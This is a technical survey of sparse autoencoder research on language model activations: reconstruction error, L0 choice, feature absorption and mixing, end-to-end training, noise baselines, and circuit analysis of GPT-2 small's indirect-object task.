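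*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared BatchTopK with TopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and raised the model's loss less. It also did better than JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, at every sparsity level on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with over ten times as many parameters, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU. However, it raised the loss less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting.

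### Larger dictionaries and higher L0

Increasing the dictionary size or L0 reduces the error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features raised the loss by 0.353 nats at an L0 of 20 and by 0.235 at an L0 of 40. With about 65,000 features and the same L0 of 40, the increase was 0.170. A ReLU SAE with 16,000 features raised the loss by 0.488, even at an L0 of 55.

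In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the squared error fell smoothly as the dictionary grew, and so did the damage to the model's predictions when L0 was held fixed. Larger dictionaries also needed more training tokens. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.6, so ten times as many features took about four times as many tokens.

Some of the error may remain at any dictionary size. For GPT-4, the OpenAI team's fitted formula has a term that depends only on k, equal to e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085). This is about 20% of the variance at k = 32 and 18% at k = 128. The estimate extrapolates to dictionaries far larger than any the team trained, and the numbers don't apply to GPT-2 small. The team suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary could capture efficiently.

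An SAE's error can fall without its features getting better. With an unlimited dictionary and k = 1, an SAE could give every activation its own direction and reconstruct everything without finding any structure. The OpenAI team therefore also tested the features themselves on GPT-2 small. For each of 61 yes/no properties of text, such as sentiment, they looked for the single feature that best predicted it. Larger dictionaries generally scored better, but as k rose, scores first improved and then got worse.

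They also removed features one at a time and measured how widely the logits changed. Removing one feature had an effect equivalent to changing about 10–14% of the logits, compared with 60% for removing one of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. A higher k made the effects more concentrated until k reached 512, when the features became dense. But a higher k made it harder to use simple token patterns to describe what activates a feature. The best k for describing features may therefore differ from the best k for tracing their effects.

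### Training on the model's output

All of these SAEs are still trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses what they reconstruct. In Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the SAE instead learns from the model's output. Training splices the SAE into the model, whose weights stay frozen, and compares the resulting prediction with the original one. They tested three losses:

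- **Standard:** ‖x − x̂‖² + L1 penalty
- **End-to-end:** KL divergence + L1 penalty
- **End-to-end with downstream reconstruction:** KL divergence + L1 penalty + squared error at later layers

An end-to-end SAE trained with the second loss could produce the right prediction by sending the model through a different computation. The third loss adds a term that penalises differences between the activations at later layers and the original ones, but it still leaves out the error at the SAE's own layer.

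Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The table compares SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts.

| Layer | Training | L0 | Features alive | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
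| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The standard SAEs needed about twice as many active features as the end-to-end SAEs to reach the same loss. At the same L0 in layer 6, both end-to-end methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAEs did. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably narrow the gap. Much of what a standard SAE reconstructs therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

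The purely end-to-end SAE did lead to different computations. With it in layer 6, the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the standard SAE, even though the predictions were about equally good. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features. Training the SAE to reconstruct later layers' activations as well largely solved both problems, and in automatic scoring the resulting features were at least as interpretable as the standard SAE's.

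End-to-end training removes the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued. If the SAE is trained to preserve the model's predictions, a small increase in loss is no longer separate evidence that its features matter. Braun and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because the goal is to explain the model's performance.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless, since a researcher can find both features and treat them as a pair.

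Feature absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE could represent "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for "starts with S". It can also use one feature instead of two, by including the "starts with S" direction in its "short" feature and leaving the general feature off for that word.

If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, representing them with separate features gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so a single combined feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The combined feature therefore lowers both L0 and the training loss.

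Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the SAE's feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and its feature 1 became a mixture of both.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 3 fired on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. The direction of the "short" feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part of its direction that remained after subtracting the "starts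 with S" component had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They did not test GPT-2 small, but absorption results from the sparsity constraint combined with features that imply one another, and there is no obvious reason for GPT-2 small to be an exception.

### Mixed features when L0 is too low

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off: a sparser SAE is easier to read but reconstructs the model's activations less accurately. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the model itself, and that an SAE trained with a different L0 learns the wrong features.

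The simplest toy model has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When an SAE started with the correct features but was trained at an L0 of 1.8, its directions for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0. If feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those directions picked up a negative amount of it. With no correlation, there was no mixing. Similarly, in a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely occur together.

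A smaller case shows why training favours this. Let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular features of strength 1, and let the SAE use only one feature per input. Suppose u₁ occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. An SAE with the correct directions misses u₂ whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If its first direction is instead 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, rescaled to length 1, the error is about 0.31 when u₁ is alone and 0.08 when both occur. The average falls to 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15.

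(In this example, u₂ never occurs without u₁, so an SAE can do better still. It can keep u₁ and use u₁ + u₂ as its other direction, which gives zero error. This is feature absorption.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. Their proof assumes an SAE without biases, in which features that occur together always mix positively, so it doesn't explain the negative mixing or why uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiment. Biases probably explain both results, since they can make up for the average of what the SAE misses, and mixing features then reduces the error only if the features are correlated.

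In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct features, also limited to 5 at a time, had an error of 4.88. Some of this gap may come from the biases, which the correct SAE did not have. A researcher comparing reconstruction scores would have preferred the trained SAE, although its features were clearly wrong. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* shows a more extreme case from the same toy model, in which an SAE trained with an L0 of 1 reconstructed better than the correct one even though its features were almost unrelated to the true ones.

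Setting L0 too high also caused mixing but left many features correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when L0 was lowered to the correct value during training, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE also merges correlated features when its dictionary has fewer features than the data. Widening the dictionary reduces this merging but makes absorption worse.

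### What is the correct L0 for a real model?

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many SAE features contain a bit of the same true feature, their directions will be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of feature directions and look for the L0 below which it rises sharply. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that L0 was around 200. SAEs with about that L0 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few features together can classify text. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

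Other evidence from Gemma 2 2B points to a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found that single features identified a token's first letter best at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. They warned against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 varied by letter. The difference may partly be due to the measures, since a probe that combines several features can work even if none of them is accurate individually. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also found that the effect of L0 depended on the measure, using data with known features. As L0 rose, scores generally fell on a measure that penalises features for firing when they shouldn't, but stayed level or improved on a more tolerant one.

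Another reason for caution is that trained SAEs may not reach the solutions that minimise their loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data where theory predicts that some features merge. None merged features, and none recovered the full set of true ones. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were far from the true ones, and about ten times as many features were active as should have been. This looks more like the toy result for an L0 that is too high.

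A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the post where the argument first appeared, agreed that there is a correct L0, but only if the goal is to extract the model's "true features". Someone who wants a short, rough description of an activation may reasonably accept mixed features. They are a bigger problem for circuit analysis, which treats each feature as something the model computes with.

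Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test GPT-2 small. Bloom's SAEs for it have L0s between 12 and 71. These might be too low, but the figure of 200 comes from models whose activation vectors are more than twice as long. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test of 61 text properties on GPT-2 small, where scores also peaked at an intermediate k.

### Choosing an SAE for circuit analysis

With an L1-trained SAE, attribution underestimates features' contributions. If a feature's true strength is 2 but its SAE activation is 1.8, its estimated contribution is 1.8(g · d), and the remaining 0.2(g · d) is counted as part of the error's contribution. A large error contribution may therefore partly come from features already in the circuit. A gated or TopK SAE avoids this bias.

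TopK has a different problem, because whether a feature is active depends on the scores of all the others. An intervention that strengthens one feature can push another out of the top k, and a first-order estimate doesn't account for this. A BatchTopK SAE with a fixed threshold avoids the problem by comparing each feature's score only with the threshold, though a feature can still cross it.

End-to-end SAEs give smaller circuits, but using the purely end-to-end kind to trace how the original model reaches its answer is risky, because later layers may compute the answer differently than they do in that model. The version with downstream reconstruction is safer. Even then, the error at the SAE's own layer can be large without being important, so its size is a poor measure of how complete the circuit is.

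Dictionary size and L0 affect what the nodes of a circuit mean. In a very wide or sparse SAE, a general feature may be missing from the circuit on prompts where a more specific feature has absorbed it. To check for this, a researcher can collect prompts on which the general feature should fire and see what fires instead when it doesn't. Feature mixing caused by a low L0 is harder to detect on a single prompt, but a researcher can repeat the analysis with a higher-L0 SAE to see whether the circuit depends on the setting. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't indicate either problem, because absorption need not increase it and mixing can reduce it.

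## Reconstruction errors compared with random errors of the same size

Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions makes its predictions worse, but any change of the same size could do the same. In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are unusually harmful by comparing reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions several times as much as the random vectors did. Later work attributed much of the difference to the kind of random vector Gurnee had used.

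### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee used Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and 2 million tokens of text, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For an activation x with reconstruction x̂, the main comparison vector was

x + ‖x − x̂‖u

where u is a random direction of length 1. Every direction was equally likely, which makes the noise isotropic. The comparison vector has exactly the same squared error as x̂. Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with one or the other, at every position, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

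At every layer, the SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random errors of the same size. They also raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference did not come from just a few tokens with very high KL.

Gurnee repeated the test with SAEs for the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The factor was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in some layers the SAE did slightly less damage than the noise. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, because replacing the output of one attention block changes far less than replacing the whole residual stream.

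### Shrinkage, compounding and variation between tokens

Bloom's SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, which makes their reconstructions shorter than the original activations. To test whether this caused the gap between reconstruction errors and random errors, Gurnee rescaled the true activation x to the length of the reconstruction x̂ without changing its direction. The KL divergence was almost zero. Rescaling x̂ to the length of x instead made the predictions slightly worse. The damage therefore comes from the reconstruction's direction, not its length.

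This doesn't completely rule out shrinkage, because weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with strengths 2 and 0.4, and each loses 0.2. The ratio between them changes from 5:1 to 9:1, and rescaling the whole vector can't restore the original ratio. A commenter who had worked on correcting shrinkage pointed out that rescaling was not quite the same as fixing each feature. Gurnee agreed that features might shrink by different proportions and suggested a way to test the corrected SAEs.

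Another possibility was that SAE errors compound across positions. If an SAE misses the same feature throughout a passage, its errors point in similar directions, whereas independent random errors may partly cancel when an attention head combines information from many positions. Gurnee therefore replaced only the activation at position 32 and measured the predictions from there onward. All the KL values fell, but the SAE reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random vector's at position 32, and also at position 33 except in layer 11.

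Gurnee also examined individual tokens. For an activation at position 48 in layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at the same distance as the reconstruction and compared their KL values with the SAE's. Across the tokens tested, many reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random vector, and many others had a much higher KL.

The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are consistently hard for SAEs. The tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare, and a reader suspected that GPT-2 had learned little about them. Gurnee thought the apparent link with rarity was a statistical illusion, because averages over a few occurrences are noisy and so rare tokens appear at both extremes. There was almost no correlation between a token's frequency and its gap. The gap also varied widely between occurrences of the same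 token, so context probably matters more than the token.

### Why SAE errors might do more damage

Gurnee had no settled explanation, but one hypothesis was that the L1 penalty makes SAEs leave out dense features, or groups of features that usually occur together. GPT-2 small's position embeddings occupy about 20 dimensions, so representing a position accurately might take 20 active features. Bloom's SAEs for the first three layers use fewer than 20 features per token in total. A mention of Central Park might also need several features, for the park, New York City, New York State and the United States. Adding noise to all of these might harm the model's predictions less than leaving some of them out.

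Other hypotheses were that some features are nonlinear, that the SAEs needed more training, and that using the same dictionary size for every layer was a mistake. The effect might also be specific to GPT-2.

One reader thought the result might be a good sign for SAEs. A model that stores features in superposition has to filter out small amounts of interference between them. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 10 typically changes the signal along any one feature direction by only about 10/√768, or 0.36. Leaving out a feature of strength 10 changes that feature's signal by the full 10. An SAE that had learned the true features but sometimes got their strengths wrong would therefore do more damage than random noise of the same size. Gurnee objected that, if this were the explanation, nearly every reconstruction would do unusually high damage, but many had done about an average amount.

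There is some evidence that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations have little effect on its predictions. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated activations in an early layer towards random directions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a pattern they called an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution, the predictions changed immediately. Heimersheim warned that this might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

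A partial replication in the comments had mixed results. The commenter tested attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, but not the residual stream, where Gurnee found the largest gap. The random vectors had the same cosine similarity to x as the reconstruction. In the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, they did much more damage than in Gurnee's test. The commenter's SAE was less accurate there, and the layer was very sensitive to large random changes. SAEs might therefore do better than random noise when errors are large and worse when they are small.

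### A more realistic baseline

Gurnee's first hypothesis was that isotropic noise was a poor comparison. Activations don't vary equally in all directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that about 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 lies along one direction. Isotropic noise doesn't follow this structure, so much of it may fall in directions the model hardly responds to.

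Gurnee gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which the model uses only 500 dimensions. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in the unused dimensions. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length. If the model is equally sensitive to all the dimensions it uses, an error confined to those dimensions would cause about twice the KL divergence of a random error of the same size. By the same reasoning, a factor of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to be unused.

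Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a baseline that takes the shape of the activation space into account:

1. Measure the mean and covariance of real activations at the chosen layer. The covariance records how much activations vary in each direction.
2. Draw two vectors, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
3. Subtract one from the other and scale the result to the length of the SAE's error.
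4. Add it to the true activation x.

A second baseline was the difference between two real activations taken from unrelated positions in the text. The subtraction removes the mean, leaving a direction along which activations typically differ. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a sum of feature directions, some with negative strengths.

Neither baseline involves x itself, unlike the direction z − x that Heimersheim and Mendel had used earlier. Moving along z − x shifts the original activation x towards another activation z, which partly erases x. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x changed the predictions more than directions without it. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying this might largely explain one of its main results, that moving towards a real activation had more effect than moving towards an artificial one.

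The gap Gurnee found mostly disappeared with the new baselines. SAE reconstructions still had a much higher KL divergence than isotropic noise, but they were generally much closer to the new baselines. In layer 6, the reconstructions and the covariance-matched noise had nearly the same KL divergence regardless of the SAE's L0, so the errors there no longer seemed pathological.

The result varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why. They mainly compared averages, and the individual curves they examined showed the result less clearly. A similar average also doesn't explain why some of Gurnee's reconstructions did much more damage than others.

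The covariance-matched noise may be quite unlike SAE errors. If 97% of the activations' variance lies along one direction, so does about 97% of the noise's squared length, but in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, less than 0.3% of the SAEs' squared error lay along that direction. Similar KL values could therefore be partly a coincidence. The baseline built from real activations is probably safer, because the dominant direction comes from extremely large activations at a few token positions, and most pairs of activations won't include one of these. This baseline also came close to the SAE's KL divergence, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the artificial noise alone.

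A better baseline doesn't make the SAE more accurate or reduce the performance lost when its reconstructions replace the model's activations. The errors seem to do about as much damage as ordinary differences between activations of the same size, so a researcher tracing a circuit can't dismiss them as harmless noise.

### The effects of L0 and end-to-end training

Lee and Heimersheim also used this method to test individual SAE features in layer 6. They chose features that were inactive in the text, added their directions to the activation at increasing lengths, and measured the change in the predictions. Every set of features changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did. Features from some SAEs, but not others, also changed them more than the covariance-matched noise did.

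Features from SAEs with a lower L0 consistently had larger effects on the output, but this is not evidence that they are closer to the features the model uses. In a forum version of the paper, Daniel Lee (2024) notes that features from sparser SAEs could simply be more aligned with the directions in which activations vary most. A low L0 can also make an SAE mix several features into one direction.

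Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the model's predictions. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end SAE's features had the smallest effects, although its training might be expected to give them the largest. Features from the version that also reconstructs later layers had less effect than a standard SAE's at short distances, but the difference shrank at longer ones. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

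When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened a standard SAE's reconstruction error without changing its direction, its effect grew much like that of the covariance-matched noise. The effect of an end-to-end SAE's error stayed small until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two activations in this layer are about 82 apart on average. Lee suggests that purely end-to-end SAEs keep KL divergence low by using parts of the space where real activations seldom lie. If so, their errors can be large without affecting the output, but their features may be less useful for explaining the original model.

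### Linear and nonlinear error

Comparisons with noise measure how much damage an error does, but not what information it contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated that information in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by trying to predict the error from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and did not test GPT-2 small.

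They fitted a matrix B so that Bx was as close as possible to the error ε, then checked the predictions on activations they had not used for fitting. This split the error into two parts:

ε = Bx + (ε − Bx)

The first part is called the linear error and the second the nonlinear error. The linear prediction accounted for 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A separate linear prediction of the error's squared length accounted for 70–95% of its variance.

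An SAE's error is linear if one fixed matrix can compute it from the activation x. Suppose x = ad₁ + bd₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular features, and the SAE has only d₁. The error is bd₂, which is linear because a matrix can keep only the part of x along d₂. If the SAE has both features but activates the second only when b is greater than 1, the error is bd₂ up to that threshold and zero above it. A matrix can't reproduce this jump, so some of the error is nonlinear.

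Engels and colleagues therefore think the linear error consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned, along with dense information that a sparse dictionary can't represent. They think the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE assigning the wrong strengths or directions to features it has learned. They call this introduced error because the SAE creates it.

Engels and colleagues' evidence for this account is indirect. In wider SAEs with the same L0, the linear error was smaller, as you would expect if these SAEs had learned some of the missing features, while the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The features from linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automatic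 test of interpretability.

They also tested the method on artificial activations made from known SAE features. Their estimates correlated strongly with the true amounts of both the noise they added to represent dense information (0.98) and the error they introduced (0.90). But the method did not work as expected in a similar test using sums of random vectors. The interpretation of the two parts therefore depends on real features being arranged somewhat like SAE features.

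Shrinkage alone could not explain the linear error. If an SAE only shortened every activation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues replaced the layer 20 activations in Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more. Nonlinear error is therefore a problem for circuit analysis even though it may contain few missing features, and widening the dictionary may not remove it.

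Replacing the encoder with a stronger algorithm for choosing the active features and their strengths, while keeping the dictionary and L0 fixed, reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. The outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error. A researcher might therefore be able to trace a little of the error back to earlier features, but most of it would remain unexplained.

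Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. This resembles Gurnee's finding that some tokens were hard at several layers, though Gurnee measured damage to the output and Engels and colleagues measured the size of the error. The proportions of linear and nonlinear error may also differ in GPT-2 small, because Engels and colleagues used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have less shrinkage than Bloom's.

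### Equal errors can lose different information

Squared error doesn't depend on direction, so two SAEs can have equally large errors and lose different information.

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small's activations after layer 8. The method fits one linear predictor to the true activations and another to their reconstructions, and penalises the SAE when the two give different predictions. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs, applying the penalty to only one SAE in each pair. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with an average of about 31 active per token.

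The penalty reduced the disagreement between predictors by 10.6–11.4% without increasing squared error, but some predictions matched the originals less closely than with the standard SAE.

The new SAEs also passed a test that their average KL divergence on ordinary text was not appreciably worse, but they did worse on indirect object identification. One reason this can happen is that Deshpande fits a new predictor to the reconstructions, and that predictor can adapt to changes in how they represent information, while the later layers of GPT-2 small have fixed weights.

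### A guarantee based on the spliced model

Average performance on ordinary text can nevertheless support a formal guarantee about the model as a whole. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived an upper limit on the original model's expected loss from the performance of the spliced model. With 95% confidence, the original model's loss is no higher than the sum of:

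- the spliced model's average loss on test text, using only features that appeared in an earlier calibration set;
- the average absolute difference between the two models' losses;
- the share of test inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration set, multiplied by the largest possible difference in loss;
- an allowance for the limited number of test inputs.

Measuring the original model's loss would give a tighter limit. The purpose of using the SAE is to test whether its reconstructions preserve enough information for the limit to be useful. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the limit as useful if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

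For GPT-2 small, they used Bloom's layer-6 SAE, kept at most the 64 strongest features, and tested it on sequences of 32 tokens. The original model had a loss of 7.19 bits and the spliced model 7.39. To keep the loss bounded, they averaged the model's predictions with uniform guesses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Bloom's. With 10,000 test sequences, the upper limit was 8.28 bits, well below the 15.62 bits from uniform guessing. About 0.7 bits of that limit accounted for limited data. A stricter version, which allows for every possible set of features of the same size as the calibration set, gave 13.96 bits with only 2,000 sequences.

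The results for Llama-3-8B show that uniform guessing is a very low standard. The last column gives the number of test sequences at which the stricter limit first beat uniform guessing.

| Llama-3-8B layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | Never |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | Never |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | Never |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | Never |
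| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

At layer 20, the SAE passed even though the spliced model's top prediction matched the original's only 36% of the time. Passing therefore doesn't mean that an SAE is accurate enough for circuit analysis.

To find out why early layers did so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced versions of Llama after each additional layer. With the SAE in layer 4 or 8, the two versions already differed noticeably at the start, and the difference grew sharply within one or two layers. In layers 12 to 20, the initial difference was smaller but built up over more layers. In layers 24 to 30, it started small and hardly grew. Early reconstructions were worse from the start, and the rest of the model also amplified their errors more. Early SAEs have more layers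 after them, but this could not be the only reason, because the effects of the SAEs already differed after the same small number of layers.

In GPT-2 small, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found similar upper limits wherever they inserted the SAE. This fits Bloom's results, in which the loss rose by no more than about 0.32 bits at any of the first eleven layers. In Llama, the average difference in loss ranged from 0.92 bits at layer 30 to 10.42 bits at layer 4. They attribute the contrast largely to how the models and SAEs were trained.

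The 64-feature limit may also have caused some of the damage in Llama's early layers. Most of Bloom's SAEs already average fewer than 64 features per token, so the limit removes little from them. The Llama SAEs were trained to use 192, so it removes two-thirds of their features. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reduced the limit from 128 features to 32, the number of sequences needed at Llama's layer 30 rose from about 1,000 to 61,000, while for GPT-2 small it stayed at about 2,000. GPT-2 small's upper limits are similar across layers, which suggests that the total damage varies little with depth. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did not trace errors from layer to layer in that model, so their results don't show how the errors grow along the way.

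## Tracing the indirect-object circuit through attention outputs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study the indirect-object (IOI) circuit. They first checked whether the SAEs preserved the information the circuit depends on, and found that the SAEs for six of GPT-2 small's twelve layers did so well enough. With these, they worked out what one of the circuit's main signals represents, a question that Wang and colleagues had left open.

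### SAEs for attention outputs

Bloom's SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier block. Kissane and colleagues, who included Bloom, trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of that layer's attention heads. At each position, each of the 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers. These vectors are joined end to end to form the SAE's input, z, which has 768 numbers, the same as the residual stream. The model multiplies z by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

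Using the vectors from before that multiplication makes it possible to see which heads a feature comes from. A feature's direction d splits into 12 slices, one for each head, and head k's share of the feature is

‖d_k‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

Training a single SAE for the whole layer, instead of one for each head, also allows for features that several heads produce together.

Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features with the largest share from each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. To check one case without the SAEs, they ablated head 10.2, which did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer, both when the model had to copy digits and when it had to complete a web address.

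The features also distinguished two induction heads in layer 5. Features from head 5.1 mostly concerned repeated sequences of at least two tokens, which suggested that this head needs a longer match than head 5.5. To test this, the researchers took real texts with such repeats and changed one token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Because only the single token "John" repeats in an IOI prompt, this result fits the IOI circuit, which includes head 5.5 but not 5.1.

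### Splicing in the SAEs on IOI prompts

Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its reconstruction and measured the average logit difference and the KL divergence. For comparison, they replaced each output with its average over prompts that had three different names, which roughly shows how much the task depends on that layer.

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features | Logit difference on IOI |
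|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | Falls |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | About the same |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | About the same |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | About the same |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | About the same |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | About the same |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | About the same |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | Falls |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | Falls |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | Rises, with high KL divergence |
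| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | Rises, with high KL divergence |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | Rises, with high KL divergence |

(The share of interpretable features comes from two raters' judgements of 30 features per layer, so it is imprecise. For layer 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%.)

The general measures are a poor guide to which SAEs work on IOI. Layer 0's SAE has the highest loss recovered and ties for the most interpretable features, but splicing it in clearly hurts performance on the task. Layer 1's SAE has the second-lowest loss recovered, yet splicing it in makes little difference. That may be because none of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit is in layer 1.

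In the last three layers, the KL divergence shows that the predictions had moved well away from the original ones, so the higher logit difference is not a sign of improvement. Kissane and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Those two heads push against the correct name, so losing part of their output would raise its logit. This could explain the increase in layers 10 and 11, but not the one in layer 9, which contains neither head.

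They also spliced in several SAEs at once, choosing the layers that contain each class of head in the circuit:

- duplicate-token heads: layers 0 and 3
- previous-token heads: layers 2 and 4
- induction heads: layers 5 and 6
- S-inhibition heads: layers 7 and 8
- name movers and negative name movers: layers 9, 10 and 11

Each SAE worked on activations that the earlier ones had changed, so their errors could compound. The SAEs for the previous-token and induction heads still preserved performance on the task. The other groups, which include layer 0 or the later layers, had large errors.

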